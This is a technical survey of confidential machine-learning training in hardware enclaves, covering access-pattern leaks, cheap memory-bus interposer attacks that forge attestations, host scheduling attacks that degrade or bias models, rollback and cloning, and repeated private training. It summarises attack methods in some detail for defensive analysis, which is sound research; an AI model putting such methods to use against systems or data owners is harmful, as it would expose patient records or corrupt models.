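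Suppose one hospital sends changes for parameters 4, 19 and 73. The server's enclave adds each change to the running total for that parameter. The host can't read the changes, but it can tell from the memory accesses which parameters they apply to. Which parameters change depends on the labels in the hospital's data, because examples of different classes change different parts of the model.

Kato and colleagues assume that the host has the current model and a set of public examples, which it can use to learn which positions in the model are typically updated for each class. In one test on CIFAR-100, each participant had images from 2 of the 100 classes and sent the largest 1.25% of its changes. The host could identify the classes with roughly 90% accuracy or better. For a hospital, this would be equivalent to revealing which diagnoses appear in its records. Sending every change would remove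 this leak, because the enclave would then update every position for every hospital.

Some attacks on finished models carry over to training better than others. Grover and colleagues' classifier needs many known examples from the same version of a model, but in training the parameters change at every step. A hospital that colluded with the host could supply known examples throughout, and training reads each record many times, so the host would have more access patterns to analyze. Nobody has shown that this is enough for the attack to work. The backward pass may add further leaks, which Grover and colleagues do not examine.

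Jo and colleagues' attack requires software that skips inactive neurons. It would not work against ordinary training, which multiplies whole matrices without skipping any neurons. It would be more relevant to systems that save work during training by selecting neurons. TENNOR does this, but it selects them obliviously.

Tokenizers and embedding tables are the clearest danger, because training on text uses the same lookups. The hospitals could tokenize their documents before encrypting them, leaving only the embedding lookups to protect. If they instead train a dense network on tables of measurements, they mainly have to protect the labels and data preparation. The case for OblivML's approach is therefore much stronger for clinical notes than for a table of temperatures and blood tests, where the protection adds very little overhead anyway.

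### What obliviousness does not cover

Obliviousness doesn't hide differences in how long instructions take, such as those that subnormal numbers cause. A host can measure these differences more precisely by interrupting the program after every instruction. Intel added a defence against this to TDX, but Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues (2025) broke it in *TDXploit* with an attack that stepped through a program with over 99.99% accuracy.

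According to Hornetz and colleagues, each step takes about 3.7 milliseconds. At that speed, a million instructions would take about an hour and a billion would take 43 days. A host could use the attack on a short, sensitive part of a program, but not on a complete training run. Hornetz and colleagues also report that Intel plans to fix the flaw.

Power use can also depend on the values in a calculation, even when the addresses stay the same. Umar and colleagues exclude it from their threat model.

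Attacks on speculative execution are more serious than access-pattern attacks because they can read protected data directly. To save time, a processor starts on later instructions before it has finished checking whether earlier ones are allowed. If a check fails, the processor discards the results, but traces of them may remain in the cache. The Foreshadow attack used such traces to recover keys from SGX enclaves. It doesn't need the program's access pattern, so making the program oblivious doesn't protect against it.

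*Making Your Program Oblivious* (Alam and Chen, 2023) also discusses load value injection, in which an attacker plants a value in one of the processor's internal buffers and the enclave briefly computes with it. Manufacturers have released patches against both attacks. Before sending their keys, the hospitals should therefore check that the attestation comes from a patched processor.

Obliviousness also doesn't hide how quickly a service responds. *Spill The Beans* (Adiletta and Sunar, 2025) describes earlier attacks on language-model services that reuse intermediate results for similar prompts. An attacker can infer from a faster answer that somebody has already sent a similar prompt. A training run that answers no queries doesn't have this leak.

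### General tools or hand-written algorithms

Alam and Chen compared hand-written oblivious programs with more automatic methods on an SGX processor. Their hand-written k-means program had 330 lines, 24 of which hid accesses in four places. With SGX-MR, a framework that hides most accesses itself, they wrote only 58 lines and had to hide accesses by hand in one place. However, such a framework works only for programs that fit its way of processing data.

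Converting a program into a logic circuit required no extra work from the programmer, but the result was usually orders of magnitude slower than the hand-written version. Compilers could in principle offer a better compromise between effort and speed. For example, Raccoon finds and rewrites the parts of a program that leak, while Obfuscuro sends all code and data accesses through oblivious RAM. Alam and Chen couldn't find a stable open-source version of any such compiler, so they did not measure any.

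Tools for neural networks can be simpler because the leaks follow a few regular patterns. Grover and colleagues built a tool that finds branches of the kind used in ReLU and replaces them with conditional moves. This replacement slowed predictions by an average of 17.18% across 11 networks.

For embedding tables, Umar and colleagues compared several general methods with one designed for the task, which replaces the embedding table with a small neural network. The network computes each row from the word's number, using the same memory accesses for every word. They tested the methods inside SGX on GPT-2 medium, a language model with 355 million parameters. The results table gives the time in milliseconds to process a 256-token prompt and to generate each further token.

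| Method | Prompt | Each new token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lookup, no protection | 183.7 | 37.2 |
| Read the whole table | 534.7 | 57.1 |
| Path ORAM | 3,355.5 | 51.5 |
| Circuit ORAM | 250.8 | 38.6 |
| Compute the row | 190.0 | 38.9 |

The choice of algorithm matters a great deal even among general methods such as Path ORAM and Circuit ORAM, two forms of oblivious RAM. Computing the rows added only about 3% to the time to process the prompt, but it required retraining the model and made its predictions slightly worse. Umar and colleagues expect computing the rows to be safe during training too, because its accesses are also fixed in the backward pass.

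The slowdown is greater for recommendation systems, which spend much of their time on lookups. On one advertising dataset, a prediction took 2 milliseconds without protection, 40 with Circuit ORAM and 17.5 with the best combination of methods.

Hand-written algorithms also did better in the one test on training. Kato and colleagues used oblivious sorting to combine the hospitals' changes to the model, which was more than ten times as fast as using Path ORAM and took only a few seconds for a model with a million parameters.

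A large slowdown in one operation may matter little overall. Hornetz and colleagues made the tokenizer's lookups oblivious, which slowed each one by a factor of 52 to 369. Each lookup still took only microseconds, far less time than the language model's own calculations.

### What would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would come from testing an attack on a complete training run on current hardware, with a standard framework, realistic batch sizes and a protected GPU. The test should measure how many records or labels the host recovers. A successful attack would show that leaving access patterns out of scope is unsafe for that kind of training, but a failure would prove less because a better attack might still work.

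A tool that verified compiled code could settle the question for a particular program, but existing tools are not reliable enough. Alam and Chen report that static analysis has rejected standard algorithms that are oblivious. Grover and colleagues acknowledge that their tool can miss branches, for instance in assembly code, so they also compare memory traces from different inputs.

Such a verifier would also answer Hunt and colleagues' objection about secret code if it ran inside the enclave, as DOVE's does. To be useful for most training, it would need to handle ordinary machine-learning libraries and GPU code.

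## Can the machine's owner be allowed near the hardware?

OblivML and Myelin assume an attacker may probe the memory wires but cannot open the processor. When those systems appeared, Intel promised protection against the same attacker. Gueron (2016), in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*, described the unit that encrypts memory in early SGX and wrote, "The only components that SGX trusts are the CPU internals." The attacker Gueron considers can read the memory chips, change their contents and put back old copies.

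Intel and AMD no longer promise that their server processors will withstand an attacker with physical access to the hardware. Intel (2025) states that its server memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". The attacks in question use an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and a memory chip and records or alters the traffic. A cloud company can fit one to its own servers, so the host that the hospitals wanted protection from can use an attack that current processors are not built to stop.

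### What changed in the memory

Early SGX gives every 64-byte line of protected memory a counter, which goes up each time the processor writes the line. The encryption depends on the address $a$ and the counter $n$ as well as the value $v$:

$$c = E_k(a, n, v),$$

where $c$ is the ciphertext and $k$ is a key that never leaves the chip. Writing the same value twice therefore gives two different ciphertexts. The processor also stores a tag, a short check value computed from the ciphertext and the counter. If someone alters the line, the tag no longer matches, and the processor refuses all further memory access until the machine restarts.

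An attacker could still put back an old line together with its old tag and counter. An integrity tree prevents this by giving the counters their own tags, which depend on other counters one level up, and so on to a few counters kept inside the processor. To replay an old line, the attacker would have to restore the old counters at every level above it, and nobody outside the chip can reset the ones inside the processor.

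The tree slows memory access, because the processor may have to fetch a counter from every level before it can verify a line. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), an Intel paper that first appeared in 2021, explains that each extra level lets the tree cover eight times as much memory. Intel dropped the tree rather than add the roughly four levels needed to go from 128 MB to the 512 GB that *SecScale* (2024) gives for the server version (128 MB × 8⁴ = 512 GB).

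Without the tree there are no counters, and the encryption becomes

$$c = E_k(a, v).$$

This is deterministic encryption, the reason ciphertexts repeat in TDX and SEV-SNP too. To keep hostile software out, server SGX marks each line with a bit that records whether protected code wrote it. At startup, trusted firmware also checks that no two protected addresses lead to the same place in memory. Johnson and colleagues compare what the two versions do against attacks on the hardware:

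| Does it stop an attacker from | Early SGX | Server SGX |
|---|---|---|
| reading data? | Yes | Only one who sees each ciphertext once |
| altering data? | Yes | No |
| putting back old data? | Yes | No |

Training rewrites the same memory locations thousands of times, so an interposer left in place for an hour records many ciphertexts for each location. Intel had published this limitation four years before anyone demonstrated the attacks, and its 2025 statement refers back to that paper.

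### Why repeated ciphertexts help an observer

Suppose the training program copies each patient's label, sepsis or no sepsis, to the same address before using it. The encryption works on blocks of 16 bytes, and the rest of the block stays the same. With made-up ciphertexts, shortened to four characters, an observer on the memory wires would see this:

| Patient | Sepsis | Ciphertext on a server | Ciphertext on early SGX |
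|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 8F2C | 41B7 |
| 2 | yes | 3AD0 | C19E |
| 3 | no | 8F2C | 5D03 |
| 4 | no | 8F2C | 07FA |

The program touches the same addresses for every patient, so it is perfectly data-oblivious. On the server, the observer still learns that patients 1, 3 and 4 have the same label and patient 2 has the other one. If a colluding hospital recognises patient 2 as its own and knows the diagnosis, the observer can infer the other patients' diagnoses.

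This works only where a block has few likely values. Four single-precision parameters fill a block, and the same four numbers will hardly ever recur together, so the ciphertexts of a model's weights reveal much less than those of its labels. Cryptographic keys also have many possible values, but they can still leak because common signing programs work through a secret number a few bits at a time, and each piece has only a handful of possible values. Anyone who recovers that number can compute the signing key from the finished signature.

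On early SGX, an interposer could see addresses but not compare values. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, used one to extract detailed access patterns. OblivML's algorithms hide those patterns, so they were a good defense against the physical attacks of their time.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues spent under $1,000 on second-hand parts to build a device for physically attacking enclaves. Defenders of enclaves had often argued that such attacks needed a laboratory and expensive equipment, and the paper cites an earlier estimate of about $170,000.

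| Attack | Technology broken | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Server SGX, older DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | A key for forging SGX attestations |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Server SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, current DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
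| DDRop (2026) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Low-cost device | Forged TDX attestations |

All of these attacks require someone to attach a device to the server's memory. TEE.fail and DDRop also require control of the software outside the enclave, which a cloud operator already has.

**WireTap** is a passive attack. Its developers, at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recorded the ciphertexts of data with few possible values and built a dictionary from ciphertext to value. An undated essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, puts the attack time at under 45 minutes. The researchers used a forged attestation to join the test version of a blockchain network that relies on SGX, and received the network's shared secret.

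**Battering RAM** uses a device that makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so the attacker can reach protected memory through an address that the processor doesn't guard. Intel describes the result as arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory. The idea came from *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025), an earlier attack that cost about $10 and broke SEV-SNP's attestation. Manufacturers responded by checking for double addresses at startup, but Battering RAM creates them after the checks have passed. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says an attacker could use Battering RAM without leaving a trace, and suggests maintenance staff or a government agency as possible culprits.

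TEE.fail brought the dictionary method to current processors. Chuang and colleagues stole the key that an Intel server uses to certify its own attestations, from a machine with Intel's best security status, "UpToDate". They needed to observe only one signing operation, and could then sign any SGX or TDX report they liked. AMD's newest processors hide ciphertexts from a hostile hypervisor, but not from someone tapping the memory wires, so the researchers could also take signing keys from a program inside an AMD confidential virtual machine, even though that program was written to run in constant time.

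They then tested software for running AI workloads on protected GPUs. They forged the virtual machine's attestation, which let them present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They passed the check and ran the workloads with no protection.

In **DDRop** (September 2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues built a small board that makes chosen writes to memory disappear, so the processor later reads old data as if they were new. The old data still decrypt correctly. The attack neither reads data nor creates double addresses. On Intel TDX, they used it to switch a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and to forge attestation reports. Earlier DDR5 devices had to slow the memory down, which an operator or customer might notice. The DDRop board runs at full speed and takes minutes to install.

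Intel says an optional integrity check on its newer server processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But an integrity check without a counter cannot detect outdated data, because old data still match their old check value.

### What a forged attestation does to training

An attacker who has stolen one valid signing key no longer needs the interposer. The key can come from any genuine server that the attacker had alone for a short while, including one bought for the purpose. The attacker runs an ordinary program on an ordinary computer and uses the stolen key to sign a report containing the measurement the hospitals expect. The report passes the hospitals' checks, and they send the attacker the keys to their records.

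OblivML fails when each hospital releases its key in response to a forged attestation report. The hospitals may have read every line of the training code, but the attacker doesn't have to run it. Hiding access patterns doesn't help, because the attacker can read the records directly. All five hospitals lose their data, since each receives an equally convincing report.

In Chiron, the failure occurs when the hospital verifies the training enclaves and opens a channel to each. The attestation report shows the Ryoan sandbox around the provider's code, but there is no sandbox. Chiron's nonce check doesn't help, because the provider controls all the impostor enclaves and can make them repeat the same number. The provider also gets the finished model, so the rule that only the hospital may query it no longer holds.

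In Myelin, each hospital's data interface sends decrypted records to approved enclaves, so an attacker with a forged report could receive them too. If the attacker were the software company, it would get the raw records, bypassing the differential privacy that was supposed to limit what it could learn from the model. The danger is greatest when the company owns the training machine.

The 2025 attacks do not work against the early SGX processors these systems were designed for, because ciphertexts on those processors do not repeat. But *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes that Intel has discontinued that version of SGX, partly because it was slow. Anyone who builds one of the three systems on a current server therefore gets the weaker memory protection. Later designs are exposed in the same way wherever a data owner releases a key based on an attestation.

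Securing the attestation keys alone would not be enough either. In one test, Chuang and colleagues extracted a blockchain application's private key directly from its enclave, without using the attestation key. Someone with an interposer on the machine that trains the hospitals' model could try to extract the keys to the patient records in the same way.

### Guards at the data center

Manufacturers and cloud companies reply that servers belong in guarded buildings. The Hacker News (2025), reporting on WireTap, relays advice to run servers in secure physical environments and choose a cloud provider with independent physical security. The Ritual employee's essay says Google's data centers have armed guards, biometric access control and six layers of physical protection. An outsider with a briefcase of equipment would struggle to get in.

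Relying on the cloud company's guards works well against outsiders but is a poor solution to the problem OblivML addresses. An article quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that enclaves are appealing because they separate whoever runs the chip from whoever secures it. If the hospitals have to rely on the company's guards, they are trusting the company again, though for less than before. They have to trust it not to tamper with its hardware, but they can still distrust its operating system and most of its administrators.

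Some in the industry think this was always the realistic aim. The same essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google until 2025. Glaze thinks it is a mistake to treat the host as fully untrusted, and describes the purpose as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive".

Whether it is too expensive depends partly on the manufacturers. The essay speculates that Intel and AMD keep their processors' root keys, and that a government could order them to hand these over. Johnson and colleagues state that Intel does keep a copy of the root key from which each single-processor machine derives its attestation key, and that its registration service receives the corresponding keys for larger machines. An agency that could compel both Intel and the cloud company would not need an interposer.

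If several cloud companies each train the same model on all the data, a disagreement between their results exposes cheating, but every company that holds the data is another place from which it can leak. Goten avoids this by splitting the records cryptographically among companies, which takes more computation and requires a new assumption about who colludes.

### Attestation that includes an address

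A guarded building doesn't help the hospitals unless they know their program runs in it, and ordinary attestation doesn't show this. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines. According to the essay, anyone can start that firmware on a TDX machine in a basement, and the attestation will look just like one from Google's data center.

A thief can also combine a compromised machine with a redirected connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. None prevented an attack in which a client verifies a legitimate server and then sends its data to a malicious one.

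Ohrimenko and colleagues already suggested in 2016 that data owners check with the cloud provider that the processor is in its data center. Several newer proposals turn this check into something a program can do. In Sakurai's, it works as follows:

1. The data center's owner reads the unique identifier of each processor from records that the manufacturer has signed.
2. The owner issues its own certificate for each identifier.
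3. The hospital performs the usual attestation, then checks that the identifier in it matches one of the owner's certificates.

Checking the processor's identifier stops an attacker from using an attestation key stolen from another machine. The manufacturer's certificate ties every attestation key to the processor it came from, so a report signed with a stolen key carries the other machine's identifier. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on Intel hardware, which is negligible compared with a training run of several hours.

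Intel's similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, covers only SGX and TDX. Sakurai reports that it now ships with Intel's attestation software. AMD can issue cloud companies signing keys that identify them. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) instead uses a separate security chip in the server. Using the chip takes a few hundred milliseconds and adds another component that must be trusted. An alliance with a similar name sends people to inspect machines and records the results in a shared register.

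All these schemes depend on the signer being honest. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers inside the organisation that owns the machines, and a dishonest cloud company could certify a server kept in its own laboratory. An independent inspector would make that harder, but would have to visit more than once because an interposer takes only minutes to fit.

### Can stolen keys be cancelled?

Manufacturers can revoke a key once they know someone has stolen it, but a careful thief gives them little reason to suspect theft, since the machine keeps working and its status stays up to date. Sakurai's scheme lets the data center's owner withdraw a certificate without waiting for the manufacturer, which speeds up revocation but does not help anyone detect the theft sooner. On Intel machines, a factory reset creates a new identity and invalidates the old endorsements. Revocation cannot retrieve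 records that a hospital has already sent.

Guards and certificates of location also do not stop attacks that need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that extracts the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. In September 2026, XCA's *Mior* presented another, in which a hostile hypervisor makes AMD's security processor write its protection tables to an attacker-controlled device instead of memory. The hypervisor can then read a confidential virtual machine or forge its attestation. *SKYFALL* shows that privileged software can recover data from AMD's confidential virtual machines through traces in the processor's cache.

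A cloud company's administrators could run software attacks from their desks, however well the building is guarded. But manufacturers accept responsibility for software attacks, at least in principle. AMD gave SKYFALL an official vulnerability number, but it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, a physical attack.

### What would settle it

Better memory encryption would restore what OblivML and Myelin assumed. It would have to produce a different ciphertext on every write and detect replayed old data, across hundreds of gigabytes, without slowing training much. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel believes no update can add this to existing processors. De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues see two sound solutions: strong cryptography, which they say Intel, AMD and Arm have abandoned, and building memory into the processor's package, which limits the amount of memory. The H100 GPU already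 keeps its memory inside the package, but this didn't stop TEE.fail from forging the main processor's attestation. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. If a manufacturer produced one, the convincing test would be for independent teams to attack it with interposers and fail, and for others to measure its speed on real training runs.

For now, whether the owner can be allowed near the hardware depends on how well cloud companies guard their machines against their own staff, and there is little public evidence on that. Researchers attacked their own servers or test networks, which shows that the attacks work but not that anyone could carry them out unnoticed in a large data center. An auditor could test this by placing harmless interposers in a few working servers, with the consent of only the company's top management, and recording how long they stay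 there.

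## Can the host change the result without reading the data?

Even if the hardware withstands every physical attack, the host controls when each thread runs, which saved file the enclave gets back and how often training starts. It might use this control to spoil a model even though it can't read the training data. For the hospitals, a sepsis model that misses cases without anyone noticing could be as harmful as a data leak.

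Ohrimenko and colleagues argue that the host can stop an OblivML run but cannot corrupt it, so any run that completes gives the right result. Hunt and colleagues make no such claim for Chiron and ask the customer to test the finished model on withheld records. In Myelin, Hynes and colleagues assume the attacker can "arbitrarily schedule program (re-)execution" and promise only that this will not expose the data.

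None of the three protects against denial of service. Kirschte and colleagues note that enclave systems generally can't prevent it, because the host can start and stop them freely. But the hospitals would notice a run that never finishes, and they could take their records to another company. An attack is harder to respond to when training appears to finish normally.

OblivML's claim holds if the result depends only on the approved code, the data and random numbers generated inside the enclave. It fails if several workers update a shared model without waiting for one another, because the result then also depends on the order of the updates, which the host can change.

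### Delaying a worker at the right moment

Chiron's workers do not wait for one another, and they rely on the host's clock to time their exchanges with the parameter server. Hunt and colleagues consider this safe because the host can't see the records, so its schedule can't depend on them. This argument is sound for confidentiality, but it doesn't show that the model will be accurate. They acknowledge that a false clock can deny service. A slow clock could also reduce the model's accuracy, which fell in their eight-enclave tests when exchanges were less frequent.

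Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues (2020), in *Game of Threads*, showed that a host can do much more damage by delaying chosen workers. They consider a customer who trains on untampered data with public code inside SGX, and name Chiron, OblivML and Myelin as examples of this setup. The attack exploits the learning rate, which training programs usually reduce as the model improves. In their tests, the rate fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

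1. The host pauses one worker early on, while that worker's learning rate is still 0.1.
2. The other workers continue until the model is almost finished.
3. The host resumes the paused worker. For the same gradient, its step is now 100 times as large as the others' and carries the parameters far past their best values.
4. The host ends training before further steps can repair the damage.

The test model, an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, normally reached over 90% accuracy. A few of these oversized steps could reduce its accuracy to that of an untrained model.

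The host can also push the model towards a particular answer. Workers draw their batches at random, so occasionally a batch contains far too many examples of one class. With batches of 64 and ten equally common classes, a worker can expect one or two batches in 200 passes through the data to have at least 30% of their images from a given class. The host pauses the worker just after it draws such a batch. It can recognise the batch by counting page faults on images of that class, but it must know which stored images those are. A CIFAR-10 image takes up 3 KB, most of a memory page.

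The table gives results for three target classes, averaged over ten runs each. Without an attack, the model chose each class about 10% of the time.

| Batch size | Target class's share of the batch | Workers delayed | How often the model chose the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 20% | 4 | 11.1–17.3% |
| 64 | 30% | 2 | 26.4–36.6% |
| 32 | 40% | 1 | 23.1–37.3% |

Another version of the attack doesn't need an outdated learning rate. The host makes many workers compute their updates from the same old parameters, using batches skewed towards the same class, and then releases the updates together. The experiments used between 20 and 1,000 workers, while Chiron's largest test had 16 enclaves.

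Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues could not find a complete system for this kind of training in SGX, so they tested the attack in two parts. Using a small program in a real enclave, which did not train a model, they confirmed that the host could pause a worker on the right batch. They measured the effect on accuracy in PyTorch outside an enclave, where they inserted the harmful updates directly. Both parts are convincing, but nobody has demonstrated the whole attack on Chiron.

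#### Who is exposed, and what helps

Chiron keeps the learning rate in the workers, so Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues conclude that Chiron is vulnerable to every version of the attack. But the provider normally controls Chiron's training code as well as the machine, so a provider that wants a biased model can write code that produces one. The attack matters more if an intruder or a rogue administrator controls the machine but not the code.

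A single Myelin enclave waits for all its threads and for every hospital's data before it continues, so delays by the host slow training but don't change the result. If several Myelin enclaves trained in parallel without waiting for one another, the host could also change their result by delaying some of them.

Attacks that use an old learning rate can be stopped by making workers wait for one another after each pass, or by keeping the learning rate on the parameter server, since pausing the server pauses every worker. Neither measure stops the attack with old parameters. Some training methods tolerate a limited number of faulty workers, but the host can delay all of them. Shuffling the records obliviously would hide which classes are in a batch, though the host could still do indiscriminate damage. The surest remedy is for workers to wait for one another at every step, which makes the result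 independent of the schedule but slows training to the pace of the slowest worker.

### What a test on withheld records can catch

Chiron's accuracy test would probably expose the stronger attacks in the table. A model that assigns 36.6% of images to a class when only 10% belong to it is wrong on at least 26.6% of the images, so its accuracy is at most 73.4%, compared with over 90% normally.

But if the hospital has never trained a model on these records, it doesn't know what accuracy to expect and can't easily tell whether 85% is the result of an attack or of difficult data.

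A smaller error aimed at one class may not change the average at all. Suppose the hospital withholds the records of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom had sepsis:

| | Honest model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases recognised (of 50) | 45 | 20 |
| Other patients classified correctly (of 950) | 900 | 925 |
| Overall accuracy | 94.5% | 94.5% |

The altered model misses 30 sepsis cases instead of 5, but it also raises fewer false alarms, so its overall accuracy is the same. The hospital should therefore count errors separately for each class, and it needs enough cases in each. With only 50 sepsis cases, chance alone typically moves the recognition rate by about four percentage points. Even a large test will miss a backdoor that responds only to a secret mark, because the withheld records don't contain the mark.

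### Old files and duplicate enclaves

Suppose training crashes after the last of 40 passes, and the host rolls the saved file back to pass 10. If the file also records the number of completed passes, the program repeats the other 30 and the hospitals lose only time. If the program keeps that number in a separate file, the host could combine the parameters from pass 10 with the number 40, and the enclave would release a partly trained model as finished. Encrypting both in one file prevents this, but the host can still return a complete old file.

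The host can also start two copies of an enclave from the same file, and on SGX both copies can decrypt the file. If the host duplicated a parameter server, half the workers could train one model and half another, with each model trained on only part of the data.

Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, examined 72 applications and found 14 that were vulnerable to duplication, three of which had protection against rollback. The vulnerable applications were typically key-value stores, which hold named values in memory. Chiron's parameter server is also a key-value store, so its nonce check is important. None of the seven machine-learning systems in the study was vulnerable. They include Plinius, secureTF and Secure XGBoost, but none of the three early systems.

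To detect an old file, the enclave needs a record of the latest version that the host can't reset. Researchers have proposed three places to keep it.

In Chiron, the data owner keeps the hash of the finished model and sends it with every query. This needs no special hardware, and extra copies of the finished model do no harm because they all give the same answers. The data owner could also keep the hash of each saved training state, but would then have to be online for every save and restart.

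The program can increase a hardware counter that never goes down and store its value in the file. If the two numbers differ after a restart, the file is old. But the machine may crash after the counter goes up and before the program saves the file, and the program can't tell this crash from an attack, as *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) explains. A counter also doesn't stop duplicates by itself, and Briongos and colleagues report that hardware counters are unavailable for SGX in the cloud.

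Systems such as ROTE, Narrator and Nimble keep the record in a group of enclaves on several other machines. If the group accepts only the next version number in sequence, it will reject a second copy's attempt to save the same version. This works as long as most of the group is running and following the protocol.

CloneBuster, from *No Forking Way* (2023), looks directly for duplicate enclaves. Each enclave keeps filling an agreed part of the processor's cache and checks whether another copy is displacing its data. CloneBuster detected duplicates very reliably, even next to a program that used the cache heavily. It adds about 800 lines of trusted code and still needs a counter to stop rollback.

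### Running private training again

Repeated training is a bigger threat to privacy than to accuracy. Suppose the software company receives a model trained with $\varepsilon = 4$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, Myelin's settings. It then starts the same enclave twice more and receives two more models, each with fresh noise. Under basic composition, the privacy losses add up:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, \qquad \delta_{\text{total}} = 3 \times 10^{-5}.$$

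In the worst case, one patient's record could then change the probability of a given set of three models by a factor of $e^{12}$, or about 163,000, compared with about 55 for a single model. If each run protected the records exactly as a single addition of Gaussian noise does, a tighter calculation would give a total $\varepsilon$ between 7 and 8, still a far weaker guarantee than the hospitals agreed to.

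Rollback makes the attack more efficient. If the program saves its state before the last training step, the host can return that file repeatedly to produce models that differ only in the last step's random choices. Averaging 100 of these models would reduce the noise from that step to a tenth.

The attacker needs to see the models, so a cloud company that receives only encrypted files gains nothing from their contents. The danger arises if the software company owns the machine or works with its owner. The software company might even repeat the training innocently, to try other settings.

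Myelin's data interface, as Hynes and colleagues describe it, gives records to any enclave running a program on an approved list, so it doesn't stop a second copy of an approved program from getting them too. They describe no limit on the number of runs and no record of how much privacy loss has already occurred. A hospital that runs the interface on its own computer could easily add both. If the interface runs on the cloud company's machine, the record also needs protection against rollback.

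Jin, Rubinstein and colleagues studied this problem in *Elephants Do Not Forget* (2024) for databases that answer questions with differential privacy. The owner sets a privacy budget, a maximum total $\varepsilon$, and the system should stop answering when the budget runs out. They compared nine existing systems and found that none protected the budget from a host that restarts the program. Their own system, ElephantDP, saves each answer and the remaining budget with a group of other enclaves before it releases the answer. After a crash, it can send the saved answer instead of computing a new one with fresh noise. Queries took 1.1 to 3.2 times as long as without this protection, and the relative overhead was lower for complex queries. The overhead would probably be small for a training run of several hours.

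Kirschte and colleagues found a gap in ElephantDP. The host can let the enclave compute an answer, measure how long it takes and stop the enclave before it saves anything. The budget is unchanged, so the host can repeat this without limit and collect timing information about the records. Their own system records the request before it starts computing:

1. The enclave checks that its saved state is the latest.
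2. It combines the hash from the previous request with the new input to make a new hash, and stores this outside the host's control.
3. It trains the model, using random numbers from a seed that it fixed during setup with contributions from all the data owners.
4. It saves the new state.

If the host interrupts the training, the stored hash allows only the same request to run again. The seed produces the same noise each time, so the host can't average the noise away by repeating the run. An ordinary security chip can store the hash.

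### False records

A hospital can spoil the model without the host's help by contributing false records, and none of the three early systems detects this. Hynes and colleagues exclude it by assuming that every data provider is honest. In Chiron, one customer supplies all the data and is the only user of the model, so it has no reason to falsify records. OblivML's integrity claim is that the agreed code ran correctly on the data the hospitals supplied, which can be true even if some of the records are false.

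Encryption and hashes can show that nobody changed a record after the hospital submitted it, but not that the record was true. CalTrain can help trace bad records after the model makes an error.

Differential privacy limits the influence of a single false record, but the protection weakens quickly as false records are added. With $\varepsilon = 4$, two false records can change the probability of a given model by a factor of up to $e^8$, or about 3,000, and a dishonest hospital could submit hundreds.

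### Proving that the promised training took place

A customer might instead ask for proof that the provider trained the model as agreed. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, but they are very slow for large models. Jin, Zhang and colleagues cite a system that needed up to 15 minutes of extra work to prove a single token from a model with 13 billion parameters. Their own system, AFTUNE, checks only samples of the training:

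1. The provider publishes a hash of the starting model, and the customer computes hashes of its own training data.
2. The provider trains on ordinary GPUs. AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network for a few training steps. The provider stores the values at the edges of each block and sends their hashes to the customer.
3. After training, the customer chooses which blocks to check. The provider could not have known the choice in advance.
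4. An enclave on the provider's side recomputes those blocks and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences.

The table shows the cost of fine-tuning two language models on 2,048 examples. The ranges cover different block sizes.

| Model | Extra training time | Data stored | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18–36% | 131–201 GB | 21–76 seconds |
| Qwen3-14B | 11–28% | 179–304 GB | 30–122 seconds |

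These tests used a simple form of gradient descent. With AdamW, which is more common and stores more data for each parameter, the overhead for Llama at the middle block size rose from 21% to 33%.

Checking every block of the Llama run would take at least 1.7 hours of enclave time, for 76 seconds of training. With blocks of four layers and eight steps, the run has at least 128 blocks, and each takes 48 seconds to check. Several enclaves could share the work.

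The chance that sampling catches a cheating provider depends on how the provider cheats. If it skips a quarter of the training steps, checking 5% of the blocks exposes it 87.3% of the time. If it replaces 10% of the training examples with poisoned ones, checking 20% of the blocks at random exposes it only 35.9% of the time, but checking 10%, chosen only from those where the data enter the network, exposes it 97.8% of the time. If it alters a tenth of the parameters in a single step, checking half the blocks exposes it only half the time.

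AFTUNE lets the provider see the training data, so in its current form it doesn't solve the hospitals' problem. The hospitals could try running the training inside protected hardware while also keeping AFTUNE's records, but nobody has measured the combined overhead. The method also assumes a fixed sequence of steps. If workers don't wait for one another, the records would have to include the order in which their updates arrived, and someone would have to decide which delays are suspicious.

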